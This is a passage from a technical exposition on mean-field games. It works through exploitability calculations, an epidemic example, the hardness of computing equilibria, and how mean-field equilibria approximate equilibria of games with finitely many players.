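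A common mistake is to let the flow change along with the deviation in step 3. If everyone stays in the two-room game, the best response is to move, which earns 0.8 against the frozen flow. If we instead reran the flow with everyone moving, the deviation would earn −0.2. That is less than the original value of 0, so the difference would be negative, but exploitability can't be negative.

### What the calculation costs

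Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. At each time step, the forward pass multiplies and adds one number for every combination of state, action and next state, and so does the backward pass. The total work therefore grows in proportion to

T · |S|² · |A|.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, each pass takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. If each action can lead to only k different states, as when a pedestrian can move only to neighbouring squares, k replaces one factor of |S| in the number of multiplications.

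This count assumes that each reward takes little computation once the flow is known. If the reward for each state-action pair depends on the share of players in every state-action pair, with a separate coefficient for each share, computing the rewards alone takes about |S|² · |A|² multiplications per time step.

The number of players does not appear in these formulas. Guo and Laurière timed a mean-field algorithm on a small road network. Each of its updates runs the flow forward and evaluates a policy backward, so it takes about as much computation as one exploitability check. Twenty updates took 0.076 seconds when the model represented 50 cars, while twenty updates of an algorithm for the actual 50-player game took about 120 seconds. The comparison does not control for the accuracy of the two results.

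### The epidemic model step by step

We can compute the exploitability of "always socialise" in Guo and Laurière's epidemic model. As before, a susceptible player who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.8 times the infected share, and illness costs 1 per period. Infected players now recover with probability 0.5, and distancing costs 0.2. Half the population is infected at the start, and the times are 0, 1 and 2.

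For the forward pass, half of the infected players recover at each step and some susceptible players fall ill. The infected share at time 1 is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45,

and the same calculation gives 0.423 at time 2. Since nobody distances, each player's expected total is minus the expected number of periods of illness, or −(0.5 + 0.45 + 0.423) = −1.373.

The backward pass starts at time 2, when the best action is to socialise because infection no longer has any consequences. The values are 0 for a susceptible player and −1 for an infected one. At time 1, a susceptible player who socialises is infected with probability 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, so the expected loss is 0.36. Distancing is better because its loss is 0.2. At time 0, a susceptible player who socialises is infected with probability 0.4. The time 1 value is −1.5 if infected and −0.2 if susceptible, so socialising is worth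 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.72. Distancing is better again, at −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. Infected players should always socialise, as in the earlier example.

| Time | Infected share | Best value if susceptible | Best value if infected | Loss from socialising if susceptible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.85 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.2 | −1.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.423 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

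The best value is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × (−1.85) = −1.125. Exploitability is −1.125 − (−1.373) = 0.248.

The best response is to distance at times 0 and 1 while susceptible. If everyone adopted it, the infected share at time 1 would be 0.25. A susceptible player who socialised at time 1 would then lose 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which equals the cost of distancing, and distancing would still be better at time 0. The best response is therefore itself an MFNE in this example, but it need not be with other numbers.

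### Where the loss arises

The last column of the table shows the Bellman slack V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a), which is the loss from taking action a once and playing optimally afterwards. As the previous section showed, exploitability is the sum of these losses over all times, states and actions, each weighted by its probability ν_t(s, a). Only susceptible players lose anything here:

- At time 0 they make up 0.5 of the population and lose 0.32 each, which contributes 0.16.
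- At time 1 they make up 0.55 of the population and lose 0.16 each, which contributes 0.088.

The sum is 0.248, as before. Almost two thirds of the loss arises at time 0, so a modeller who wants to improve the policy should start there.

The phrase "playing optimally afterwards" affects how the loss is divided between the two times. A player who distances only at time 0, then socialises at time 1, gains 0.128 on average instead of 0.16. A player who distances only at time 1 gains 0.088. These gains add up to 0.216, which is 0.032 less than the total. The difference arises because a player who distances at time 0 is more often still healthy at time 1, and so can benefit from distancing again. The identity assigns this 0.032 to time 0.

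We can also break exploitability down by starting state. A player who starts out susceptible could gain 0.416 by switching to the best response, and one who starts out infected could gain 0.08. These gains average to the exploitability, 0.248. Players who start out infected already take the best action at time 0, but half of them recover and then make the mistake at time 1. This breakdown shows who would benefit from a better policy. To find which decisions to change, we can break exploitability down by Bellman slack instead.

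### When the best response is only approximate

Tables become impractical when the state space is very large or continuous. Researchers then often train a policy by reinforcement learning, which improves it through simulated experience, and use the trained policy in place of the exact best response. This gives only a lower bound. Exploitability is a maximum over all policies, so for any particular policy π′,

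J(π′; ν^π) − J(π; ν^π) ≤ Expl(π).

If a learner in the epidemic model found only "distance at time 0", the exploitability estimate would be 0.128 instead of 0.248, and if it found no improvement, the estimate would be 0. A low estimate may therefore mean that the policy is near equilibrium or that the learner is weak, but a clearly positive estimate does show that the policy is not an equilibrium.

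An upper bound comes from the theory of linear programming. Take any numbers v_t(s) that satisfy

v_t(s) ≥ r_t(s, a, ν_t) + Σ_s′ P_t(s′ | s, a, ν_t) · v_{t+1}(s′)

for every time, state and action, with v_{T+1} = 0. Guo and Laurière show that such numbers are upper bounds on what a player can earn from each state, so

Expl(π) ≤ Σ_s μ_0(s) v_0(s) − J(π; ν^π).

The bound is exact if v is the true best value. In the epidemic model, we can get a valid v without computing an exact best response by pretending that distancing is free. A susceptible player then loses nothing, an infected player expects −1.75 from time 0, and the average is −0.875. This gives an upper bound of 1.373 − 0.875 = 0.498. The true exploitability, 0.248, lies between this and the lower bound of 0.128.

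A learned value function will usually violate the inequalities somewhere. If no violation exceeds η, adding η·(T + 1 − t) to every v_t(s) makes them all hold and raises the upper bound by (T + 1)·η. But η must be at least the largest violation over all states, which a sample of states may miss.

Simulation also adds noise. In the epidemic example, the total reward of one simulated player has a standard deviation of about 0.9, both for "always socialise" and for the best response. The estimated gain of 0.248 therefore has a standard error of about 0.13 with 100 independently simulated players for each policy, and about 0.013 with 10,000. An estimate can exceed the true exploitability by chance, although the expected gain of any fixed deviation cannot. If the modeller compares many candidate deviations and picks the one with the highest estimated gain, that estimate will tend to be too high,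 because it probably includes noise in its favour. Running new simulations of the chosen deviation removes this bias.

The flow may also come from a simulation with finitely many players. An error in the flow affects both terms of the difference, as the wrong forecasts did in the previous section.

### An objective that is zero at equilibrium

One way to search for an equilibrium is to minimise exploitability directly. Exploitability contains a maximum over policies, so evaluating it requires solving a decision problem, and it can have kinks where the best response changes. Guo and Laurière describe an alternative, Mean-Field Occupation Measure Optimization (MF-OMO), which replaces the inner maximisation with extra variables.

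The variables are a candidate flow ν, a guess v_t(s) at the best values, and a non-negative number z_t(s, a) for each time, state and action, which stands for the Bellman slack. The objective is the sum of three terms:

- Flow error: the sum of squared errors in the flow equations, so this term is 0 if ν is a flow that some policy generates.
- Value error: the sum of the squares of z_t(s, a) − [ v_t(s) − r_t(s, a, ν_t) − Σ_s′ P_t(s′ | s, a, ν_t) v_{t+1}(s′) ], so this term is 0 if z is the slack implied by v.
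- Complementarity: the sum of ν_t(s, a) · z_t(s, a), so this term is 0 if the population uses only actions with no slack.

None of the terms can be negative. If all three are 0, then ν is consistent. Since z is non-negative, v satisfies the inequalities above and is an upper bound on what a player can earn. The third term is then the gap between that bound and what the population earns, so if it is 0, no player can do better. Conversely, every equilibrium gives an objective of 0 if v is the true best value and z is the true slack. The equivalence requires bounded rewards but not monotonicity or uniqueness.

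If we fill in a policy's own flow, the best values and the true slack, the first two terms of the objective are 0 and the third is the policy's exploitability ε. In the epidemic example, this gives 0.248 for "always socialise". But the objective can be lower than the exploitability for the same flow, because small errors add little once squared. If we reduce z for socialising while susceptible from 0.32 to 0.07 at time 0, and from 0.16 to 0 at time 1, the objective falls to about 0.123. A small objective value therefore does not itself bound exploitability, and it is safer to compute exploitability by running the forward and backward passes on the final policy.

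The objective is smooth if rewards and transitions are, so standard gradient methods apply. Guo and Laurière prove that if projected gradient descent starts close enough to an equilibrium, with a suitable step size and under technical conditions on rewards and transitions, the exploitability of the resulting policies goes to 0. Because the objective is generally not convex, the method may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium if it starts far from one.

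One numerical test used a herd game with five locations, three of which tied for the best, so the game had at least three equilibria. The test ran NAdam, a gradient method, from 20 random points near each of these three equilibria. After 400 iterations, at least 95% of the runs in every group had reduced exploitability to a thousandth of its initial value or less. When the starting points were within 0.05 of an equilibrium, 65% to 75% of the runs ended closest to that equilibrium, compared with 25% to 45% when the starting points were up to 1.0 away. Varying the starting point can therefore reveal several equilibria of the same game.

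### Finding an equilibrium is harder than checking one

In a tiny game, a fast check is enough to find an equilibrium. In the two-room game, we could compute the exploitability at p = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and pick the p with the lowest exploitability. This search quickly becomes infeasible as games grow. On a 15-by-15 grid with five possible moves and 20 time steps, a policy has up to 18,000 free probabilities, and trying only ten values for each would give 10^18,000 combinations.

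Yardim and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this difficulty in general, unless a widely held conjecture is false. Their result concerns PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. The typical one, End-of-the-Line, uses a network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. The network is too large to write down, but a short program computes the neighbours of any point. We start at a point with a link out and none in. Following the links must lead to an end, because the network is finite and the path cannot loop back on itself. But the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

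A problem is in PPAD if we can translate it efficiently into End-of-the-Line. It is PPAD-complete if we can also translate End-of-the-Line efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), researchers widely believe that PPAD problems are harder than those with polynomial-time algorithms but easier than NP-hard ones.

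Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate MFNE is PPAD-complete even with two time steps and transitions that do not depend on the population. The tolerance in this theorem is ε/|S| for some fixed ε, so it shrinks as the number of states |S| grows. The theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm for a tolerance that does not depend on |S|.

A second theorem covers rewards that are linear in the population distribution, and its proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Take any two-player game and build a mean-field game from it:

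1. Half of the population starts in a state for player 1 and the other half in a state for player 2.
2. At the first step, each member of the population picks one of their player's strategies and moves to a state that represents it.
3. At the second step, each receives the average payoff of that strategy against the strategies that the other half picked.

The first half's distribution over strategies is then player 1's randomised strategy, and the second half's is player 2's. A policy with low enough exploitability is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, so an algorithm that solved all such mean-field games quickly would also solve all two-player games quickly. The tolerance ε is part of the input in this theorem, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

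In stationary games, even checking a policy can be hard. The forward pass has no given starting distribution, so one first has to find a distribution that stays unchanged under the policy. Yardim and colleagues prove that this step alone is PPAD-complete. If the distribution is given along with the policy, the check is easy again, because applying the flow equations once shows whether the distribution stays unchanged. Finding the distribution is also easy if each step of the dynamics brings any two distributions closer together, since repeated steps then converge to a single distribution.

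These theorems cover the worst case, but algorithms can use the structure of particular games. Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, prove that under a Lasry–Lions type of monotonicity condition, the latest policy of their algorithm converges to an equilibrium without averaging over earlier policies. Light (2025), in *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions*, gives algorithms that don't need monotonicity. They apply to stationary games in which players respond to only a few summary numbers, such as a price, and they converge from any starting point under mild assumptions. With a single summary number, the search has one dimension, however many states there are. In the two-room game, for instance, it is enough to find the share p at which the advantage of moving, 0.8 − 2p, crosses 0.

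The required accuracy also affects how hard it is to compute an equilibrium in a related family of games with finitely many players. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) studies one-shot games in which payoffs depend only on how many players choose each strategy, but each player may have a different payoff table. Polynomial-time algorithms for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium were already known for a fixed number of strategies and a fixed ε. Liu shows that if ε shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of players, the problem takes longer than any polynomial in n even with three strategies, assuming that End-of-the-Line takes exponential time. Mean-field games with identical players avoid one source of this difficulty, since Liu's proof relies on players who respond differently to the same crowd.

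## Does the equilibrium hold up with finitely many players?

An MFNE is an exact equilibrium of a game with infinitely many players. If N players all use the MFNE policy π̂, one of them can usually gain a little by switching to another policy. Under fairly mild conditions, the largest such gain goes to 0 as N grows, so the common policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium whose ε shrinks to 0. The number of players needed for a good approximation depends heavily on the game. Ten are enough in the two-room game, but a million are too few in some games with long horizons.

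### What the theorems state

Guo and Laurière give the simplest version. Suppose there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, the transition probabilities do not depend on the crowd, and every reward r_t(s, a, ν) is continuous in ν. Then for every MFNE π̂ and every ε > 0, there is a number N′ such that in any game with N ≥ N′ players who all use π̂, no player can gain more than ε by switching to another policy that depends only on time and the player's own state.

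N′ depends on ε and on the game, but the same N′ works for every deviation. The theorem gives no formula for it.

The result carries an equilibrium of the mean-field game over to the finite game. Guo and Laurière prefer this direction because it does not assume an exact equilibrium of the finite game and because it justifies solving the mean-field game in practice. Whether the equilibria of large finite games approach an MFNE is a separate question.

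The condition on transitions is restrictive. It excludes Guo and Laurière's own epidemic and traffic models, where the crowd affects how a player moves. Saldi and colleagues cover such games. Their Theorem 4.1 has the same form as the statement above, with costs in place of rewards. Its main assumptions are:

- Costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the player's state, the player's action and the population's distribution.
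- A small change in the population's distribution changes costs and transitions only a little, in all states and for all actions at once.
- The set of actions is compact, and neither costs nor states grow too fast relative to the discount factor.
- The equilibrium policy is continuous, which means that players in nearby states choose each action with nearly the same probability.

With finitely many states and actions, these assumptions only require costs and transitions to be continuous in the population's distribution. The condition on the policy holds automatically because no other states are arbitrarily close to a given one.

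With a continuum of states, the condition that the policy be continuous matters. Suppose every player's position at time 1 equals the average of the crowd's random starting positions, and this average is 0 in the mean-field game. Under π̂, players go left from positions up to 0 and right from positions above 0. In the mean-field game everyone goes left. With N players the average is slightly above 0 about half the time, and then everyone goes right, however large N is. Saldi and colleagues concede that no general condition on the game easily guarantees a continuous policy. In their worked example, where a player's next state is a function of the current situation plus random noise, the policy is continuous if every state has a unique best action.

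They add that the theorem also holds for a finite horizon and from later starting times. If N players begin at time τ in states drawn independently from the equilibrium distribution μ_τ, the policy from τ onward is again an approximate equilibrium.

Yardim and colleagues require Lipschitz continuity and in return obtain explicit rates.

| | Guo and Laurière | Saldi and colleagues | Yardim and colleagues |
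| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States | Finitely many | Possibly infinitely many | Finitely many |
| Horizon | Finite | Infinite and discounted, or finite | Finite, or stationary and discounted |
| Players respond to | Others' states and actions | Others' states | Others' states |
| Transitions | Independent of the crowd | Continuous in the crowd | Lipschitz in the crowd |
| Rewards | Continuous in the crowd | Continuous in the crowd | Lipschitz in the crowd |
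| Deviations | Depend on time and own state | Depend on time and own state | Depend on own state, and on time if the horizon is finite |
| Rate | None | None | Explicit |

### How the proof works

As before, let J^i(π′ | π̂) be player i's expected total reward in the N-player game if i uses π′ and the others use π̂. Let ν be the flow that π̂ generates in the mean-field game. Suppose that N is large enough for J^i(π′ | π̂) and J(π′; ν) to differ by at most ε/2 for every policy π′. Then

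J^i(π′ | π̂) ≤ J(π′; ν) + ε/2 ≤ J(π̂; ν) + ε/2 ≤ J^i(π̂ | π̂) + ε.

The first and last inequalities switch between the finite-player game and the mean-field game, and the middle one holds because π̂ is a best response to ν. So player i gains at most ε from any deviation. If π̂ is only an ε_0-MFNE, the middle inequality holds only up to ε_0, and the gain is at most ε_0 + ε.

The main work is to show that the two payoffs are close. If transitions do not depend on the crowd, this takes three steps:

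1. The empirical distribution approaches the flow. The other N − 1 players move independently of one another, and each of them is in state s and takes action a at time t with probability ν_t(s, a). By the law of large numbers, their empirical distribution is close to ν_t when N is large.
2. One deviator barely moves it. Adding the deviating player changes each entry of the empirical distribution by at most 1/N, whatever that player does.
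3. Both payoffs approach their mean-field values. The deviator's own path has the same probabilities in both games, so only the rewards differ. Since rewards are continuous on a closed and bounded set of distributions, a small change in the distribution changes them all by a small amount. Large fluctuations are rare, and they contribute little because rewards are bounded.

None of these estimates depends on π′, which is why a single N′ works for all deviations.

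If transitions depend on the crowd, the players influence one another and are no longer independent. Saldi and colleagues then argue by induction over time. Suppose the empirical distribution is close to the flow at time t. Given everyone's states and actions at that time, the players' next states are independent, so the empirical distribution at time t + 1 is close to its expected value. We get that expected value by applying the flow equations to the empirical distribution instead of to ν_t. Since the equations are continuous, it is close to μ_{t+1}. Including the deviator in the average or leaving them out causes errors of order 1/N at each step.

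In the finite game, the deviator's transition probabilities depend on the random crowd. They are close to the mean-field ones at each step, so another induction shows that the deviator's state has nearly the same distribution in both games. If the horizon is infinite, discounting makes the rewards after some late time negligible, so it is enough to bound the error over finitely many steps.

### What a deviating player can see

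All three results compare π̂ only with policies that ignore the positions of the other players. This restriction makes no difference in an infinite population, but in a finite one a player who observes the others' positions may be able to exploit their random fluctuations.

For example, suppose moving is free in the two-room game and players can switch rooms a second time, at time 1, before the reward arrives at time 2. One MFNE is to choose a room at random at time 0 and stay in it. A deviator who sees only their own room can't gain, because both rooms hold the same number of other players on average. But a deviator who sees everyone at time 1 can switch to the emptier room, which gains about 0.4/√N on average, or 0.04 with 100 players.

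The gain still goes to 0 as N grows, and under Guo and Laurière's conditions this is true in general. The bound on the rewards in step 3 covers all states and actions at once, so it holds however the deviator chooses actions. Information about the other players doesn't help against the fixed flow. The theorem therefore extends to deviators who see everything, although for a given N they may gain more than deviators who see less.

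### The player's own weight and random fluctuation

In the proof, the approximation error comes from two sources. The first is the player's own weight in the empirical distribution, which contributes an error of order 1/N. The second is random fluctuation in the other players' behaviour, which is larger, of order 1/√N, but does not always affect the player's expected reward.

In the two-room game, the reward is linear in the share of players in each room. A random surplus of players in a room costs as much as an equal deficit gains, so fluctuations cancel on average and only the player's own weight matters. Suppose that the other N − 1 players move with probability 0.4. If the player counts towards the shares, the expected payoffs are

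staying: 1 − (1 + 0.6(N − 1))/N = 0.4 − 0.4/N,

moving: 1 − (1 + 0.4(N − 1))/N − 0.2 = 0.4 − 0.6/N.

A player who uses the common policy expects 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, which is 0.4 − 0.48/N. The best deviation is to stay for certain, and it gains

0.08/N.

This is 0.008 with ten players and 0.0008 with 100.

Staying is slightly better because a player who joins a room raises its share by less when the room is fuller. If a share x of the other players are in a room, joining them brings its share to x + (1 − x)/N. The left room holds 60% of the players in equilibrium, so staying there raises its share by less than moving raises the other room's. In the exact symmetric equilibrium of the N-player game, the probability of moving is therefore lower, at 0.4 − 0.1/(N − 1), or about 0.389 for ten players. If players counted only the others when computing the shares, staying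 and moving would both have an expected payoff of exactly 0.4, and the MFNE would be an exact Nash equilibrium for every N ≥ 2.

The same calculation works for any one-shot congestion game in which action a pays a fixed amount u(a) minus λ times the share of players who choose it. Guo and Laurière use rewards of this kind to illustrate their theorem. If the MFNE chooses action a with probability p_a, and p_max is the largest of these probabilities, exploitability in the N-player game is

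(λ/N) · ( p_max − Σ_a p_a² ).

In the two-room game λ = 1, so this is (0.6 − 0.52)/N, as above. It is at most λ/(4N), and is 0 if players use each of their chosen actions equally often.

The general proof gives a much weaker bound because it adds up the sizes of the fluctuations without letting them cancel. In the two-room game, the share of players who move typically differs from 0.4 by about 0.39/√N. The chain of inequalities counts this error twice, which gives a bound of 0.078 for 100 players, about a hundred times the true exploitability.

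In other games the fluctuations don't cancel. Suppose each player chooses once between A and B, and B always pays 1. A pays 1 as long as at most half of the players choose it. Above one half, its payoff falls in a straight line, reaching 0 when 60% choose it. Choosing A with probability 1/2 is an MFNE, because both actions pay 1. In a finite population, A pays less than 1 whenever slightly more than half of the players happen to choose it, and still pays only 1 when slightly fewer do. A player who always chooses B instead of mixing avoids this loss and gains about 1/√N, or 0.01 with 10,000 players.

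The kink in A's payoff at one half matters because, with a smooth reward, the effects of a surplus and an equal deficit would nearly cancel. The remaining effect would be proportional to the variance of the share, p(1 − p)/N, so the whole error in one-shot games with smooth rewards is of order 1/N. If rewards are only known to be Lipschitz, the guaranteed rate is 1/√N.

### A reward that jumps

The continuity assumption matters. In a variant of the last game, A gives a payoff of 1 if at most half of the players choose it and 0 otherwise, while B still gives 1. This is the earlier bar example, except that staying home now has the same payoff as going to an uncrowded bar. Choosing A with probability 1/2 is again an MFNE, because exactly half of an infinite population then chooses A, and both actions give 1.

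Now take an even number N of players. Someone who chooses A receives 1 only if at most N/2 − 1 of the other N − 1 players choose A too. Each of the others does so with probability 1/2, and N − 1 is odd, so by symmetry this happens with probability exactly 1/2. Choosing A is therefore worth 0.5 and choosing B is worth 1. The common policy earns the average of the two, 0.75, and a player who switches to B for certain gains

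1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

The exploitability is 0.25 for every even N, however large. For odd N it is larger, at 0.375 for three players and about 0.27 for 101, and it approaches 0.25 as N grows.

| MFNE policy in | 100 players | 10,000 players | 1,000,000 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-room game (linear reward) | 0.0008 | 0.000008 | 0.00000008 |
| Game with a sloping payoff for A | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
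| Game with a jump in A's payoff | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The population is exactly at the jump, so the smallest fluctuation can change A's payoff from 1 to 0. Other equilibria of the same game don't have this problem. Choosing A with any probability below 1/2 is also an MFNE, since A's payoff is still 1. If the probability is 0.49, exploitability is about 0.21 with 100 players, 0.011 with 10,000 and practically 0 with a million, because a majority for A becomes less likely as the number of players grows. When transitions do not depend on the crowd, the proof uses continuity only at the flow that π̂ generates. A modeller whose rewards contain thresholds, such as a road that closes above a certain load, can therefore check whether the equilibrium flow lies on a threshold.

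### How the error grows with the horizon

Over several time steps, fluctuations can accumulate. Yardim and colleagues bound the effect in games with rewards between 0 and 1. They write H for the number of time steps, which is T + 1 in the notation here. Their bound depends on a number L such that if two populations use the same policy and their distributions are d apart, they are at most L·d apart one step later.

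Let e_t be the expected distance between the distribution of the N players at time t and the mean-field flow. The starting states are random, so e_0 is at most c/√N for some constant c. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds a new random error of the same size, so

e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + c/√N,

and therefore

e_t ≤ (1 + L + L² + … + L^t) · c/√N.

At the tenth time step, the sum in brackets is 10 if L = 1 and 1,023 if L = 2. The error is proportional to 1/√N, so offsetting this roughly 100-fold increase takes about 10,000 times as many players.

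These errors affect a deviating player in two ways. They change the reward at each step, and they change the player's own transition probabilities, which leads to further errors at later steps. Adding everything up, Yardim and colleagues find that the exploitability of the MFNE policy in the N-player game is at most of the order of

- H²/√N if L < 1,
- H³/√N if L = 1,
- H²·L^H/√N if L > 1.

A separate term of order 1/N accounts for the deviator's own weight, including its effect on other players' transitions. This term also grows exponentially with H if L > 1.

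If transitions don't depend on the crowd, L is at most 1, because applying the same transition rules to two populations never increases the distance between them. The bound is then looser than necessary. The players are independent at every time, so errors in the distribution don't build up from one step to the next, and the three-step proof gives a bound proportional to H/√N.

The bound is also loose in the number of states. Yardim and colleagues use c ≈ 1.25·|S|. With 1,000 states and 10,000 players, this gives a starting error of 12.5, although the distance between two distributions, measured as the sum of absolute differences, is at most 2. A sharper estimate of the starting error is √(|S|/N), or about 0.32.

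With finitely many states, the error bound does at least shrink like 1/√N, however many states there are. With continuous states, the rate often worsens with the dimension. Yardim and colleagues cite a 2013 result by René Carmona and François Delarue for continuous-time games, in which the error is of order N^(−1/(d+4)) when the state has d dimensions. For d = 3 and 10,000 players, this factor is about 0.27, compared with 0.01 for 1/√N. Cont and Hu's bound for players who differ, described earlier, worsens similarly with the dimension.

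The epidemic model has L > 1 when few players are infected. Suppose as before that everyone socialises, that infection has probability 0.8 times the infected share, and that recovery has probability 0.4. A small infected share then grows by a factor of about 1.4 per step. If each player starts out infected with probability 0.1%, the infected share in the mean-field flow rises towards one half. But in a population of 1,000, there is a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance that nobody is infected at the start, in which case nobody ever falls ill. A player who distances because of the mean-field forecast then gives up socialising for no benefit. With 100,000 players, the chance that nobody starts out infected is negligible.

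### A game where fluctuations take over

Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which fluctuations grow exponentially and the MFNE policy performs badly, so the exponential growth in the bound is not just the result of a crude proof.

The game has two rooms, Left and Right, and two actions, A and B. Half of the population starts in each room in expectation. Time runs in rounds of two steps:

1. Each player chooses A or B and moves to a state that records the player's room and choice. There are four such states, which together with the two rooms makes six.
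2. Each player receives a reward and then goes to one of the two rooms at random, with the same probabilities for everyone.

The probability of going to Left depends on the share x of players who were just there. It is 1/2 when x = 1/2, and it changes eight times as fast as x until it reaches 0 or 1. If 51% of the players were in Left, each player goes there next with probability 58%. If 58% were there, everyone goes there next and stays.

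The players' choices don't affect any of this, only the rewards. A player who chose A receives the size of the room they were in, and a player who chose B receives the size of the other room, both divided by the size of the larger room. Players also receive a small bonus for choosing the action that fewer players in their room choose, and another small reward term determines what they do in the second step.

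In the mean-field game, exactly half of the population is in each room in every round. A and B both give a reward of 1 apart from the bonus, and the bonus makes a 50–50 choice between them the only mean-field Nash equilibrium.

With N players, the share in Left does not start at exactly one half. With 10,000 players, it is typically off by about 0.005. This error grows to about 0.04 in the next round and about 0.32 in the round after that, and then all players are in the same room for the rest of the game. Each hundredfold increase in N typically delays this by only one round.

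Once everyone is in the same room, choosing A gives a reward of 1 and choosing B gives 0. Players who follow the MFNE still choose each with equal probability and receive about 0.5 per round. A deviator who always chooses A receives about 1, without needing to see anyone else. Before the players have all gathered in one room, always choosing A does no worse than the 50–50 policy, apart from the bonus, because a player is more likely to be in the larger room. With 10,000 players and a horizon of 40 steps, or 20 rounds, the deviator gains about 0.5 in each of roughly 17 rounds, for a total of about 8.5. The highest possible total reward is around 20.

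The formal theorem states that either N is at least of order 2^H, or exploitability is at least of order H. The constants in the proof are crude. Ignoring the small bonuses, the lower bound on exploitability is

H/4 − 24 − (5/9)·log_5 N,

which is positive for 10,000 players only if H is above about 108. The calculation for 40 steps shows that the effect starts much earlier.

This lower bound and the general upper bound are both exponential in the horizon H, but with different bases, so they do not determine exactly how many players a given accuracy requires. Together they show that for some games the number of players required is exponential in H. Yardim and colleagues add that a more complicated game brings the base of the lower bound close to the Lipschitz constant of the transitions, so steeper transitions require more players.

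Yardim and colleagues also note that if everyone always chooses A in the finite game, the exploitability per time step is at most of order log N / H, which is small when the horizon is long. In the mean-field game, "always choose A" isn't an exact equilibrium, but a player who deviates gains only the small bonus in each round. So in this example an approximate MFNE is close to an equilibrium of the finite game, while the exact MFNE is not. An algorithm that searched for the policy with the lowest mean-field exploitability would pick the exact MFNE, which is the wrong choice for the finite game.

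The difficulty goes away if the horizon is short, if transitions change only slowly with the crowd, or if they don't depend on the crowd at all. A modeller can test for the difficulty in a specific game by simulating N players who all use π̂ and comparing their distribution over time with the flow.

### Stationary games

In the stationary version, the players start in states that they draw independently from the equilibrium distribution μ̂ and then use the same policy forever. The same two cases arise. If a step of the population's dynamics never increases the distance between two distributions, whatever the policy, Yardim and colleagues prove that exploitability in the N-player game is at most of order

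1 / ( (1 − γ)³ · √N ).

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by 1,000, while the highest possible total reward, 1/(1 − γ), rises only tenfold. Even well-behaved games are therefore harder to approximate when players care about the distant future.

If the dynamics can push distributions apart, the rate in N itself can be worse. For every γ between 1/√2 and 1, a modified version of the six-state game has a single stationary equilibrium, whose exploitability with N players is at least of order

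N^(−log_2(1/γ)).

The exponent comes from the time a fluctuation takes to grow. If the initial error of about 1/√N at least doubles every two-step round, it reaches full size after at most about log_2 √N rounds, or log_2 N steps. From then on the deviator gains a fixed amount per round, but discounting has multiplied the value of these gains by γ^(log_2 N), which equals N^(−log_2(1/γ)).

For γ = 0.9 the exponent is about 0.15, so halving the lower bound takes roughly 96 times as many players, whereas halving an error under the usual 1/√N rate takes four times as many. For γ = 0.99 the exponent is about 0.0145, and halving the lower bound takes more than 10^20 times as many players. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the lower bound stops shrinking with N.

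The construction uses a different game for each N, because the bonus that makes the equilibrium unique has to shrink as N grows. The result therefore limits the guarantee that can be proved for all Lipschitz games of this size. It does not give the rate at which the error falls in one fixed game as players join.

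## Which finite-player equilibria does the mean-field definition miss?

The theorems in the previous section start from an MFNE and carry it over to N players. In the other direction, equilibria of the N-player games approach an MFNE as N grows, under the usual continuity conditions, provided that each player's policy depends only on time and the player's own state. If players can also observe the population, some equilibria persist for every N but have no counterpart in the mean-field game, because they rely on everyone reacting to a single deviator.

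### A contribution game

Suppose N players decide in every period whether to contribute to a common project. Each player receives twice the share of players who contribute, and contributors pay 1. The horizon is infinite, the discount factor is γ = 0.9, and everyone observes the share who contributed in the previous period.

Each player gets 2 − 1 = 1 per period, or 10 in total, if everyone contributes, and 0 if nobody does. A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 2/N from that contribution, so with more than two players, contributing lowers that player's payoff for the period.

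Now suppose everyone follows the policy "contribute until anyone stops, then never again". A player who stops while the others contribute receives 2 − 2/N in that period and nothing afterwards. Continuing to contribute is worth 1/(1 − γ). The policy is therefore an equilibrium if

1/(1 − γ) ≥ 2 − 2/N, which means γ ≥ (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)).

This threshold is 0.44 for ten players and stays below 1/2 for every N. With γ = 0.9, continuing to contribute is worth 10 to a player and stopping is worth less than 2, whether there are ten players or a million. The threat to stop contributing is also credible, because a player who contributes alone loses 1 − 2/N per period.

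In the mean-field game, one player's action does not change the shares x_t. A player receives 2x_t either way and saves 1 by not contributing, so "never contribute" is the only best response to any flow and the only MFNE. If the population uses the "never again" policy, the share stays at 1 when one player stops, so nobody reacts, and a player who never contributes collects 20 instead of 10. The finite games have an equilibrium worth 10 for every N, while the only MFNE is worth 0.

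### Many equilibria, with and without a last period

*Discrete Mean Field Games: Existence of Equilibria and Convergence* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) includes this game with 1 added to every payoff. In the equilibria it describes, players refuse to cooperate for k periods, then cooperate for as long as everyone has followed this pattern. In the contribution game, such an equilibrium is worth 10·γ^k, which is 10 for k = 0, about 5.9 for k = 5 and about 3.5 for k = 10. The finite game therefore has infinitely many equilibria of this kind, and all of them fail in the mean-field game for the same reason.

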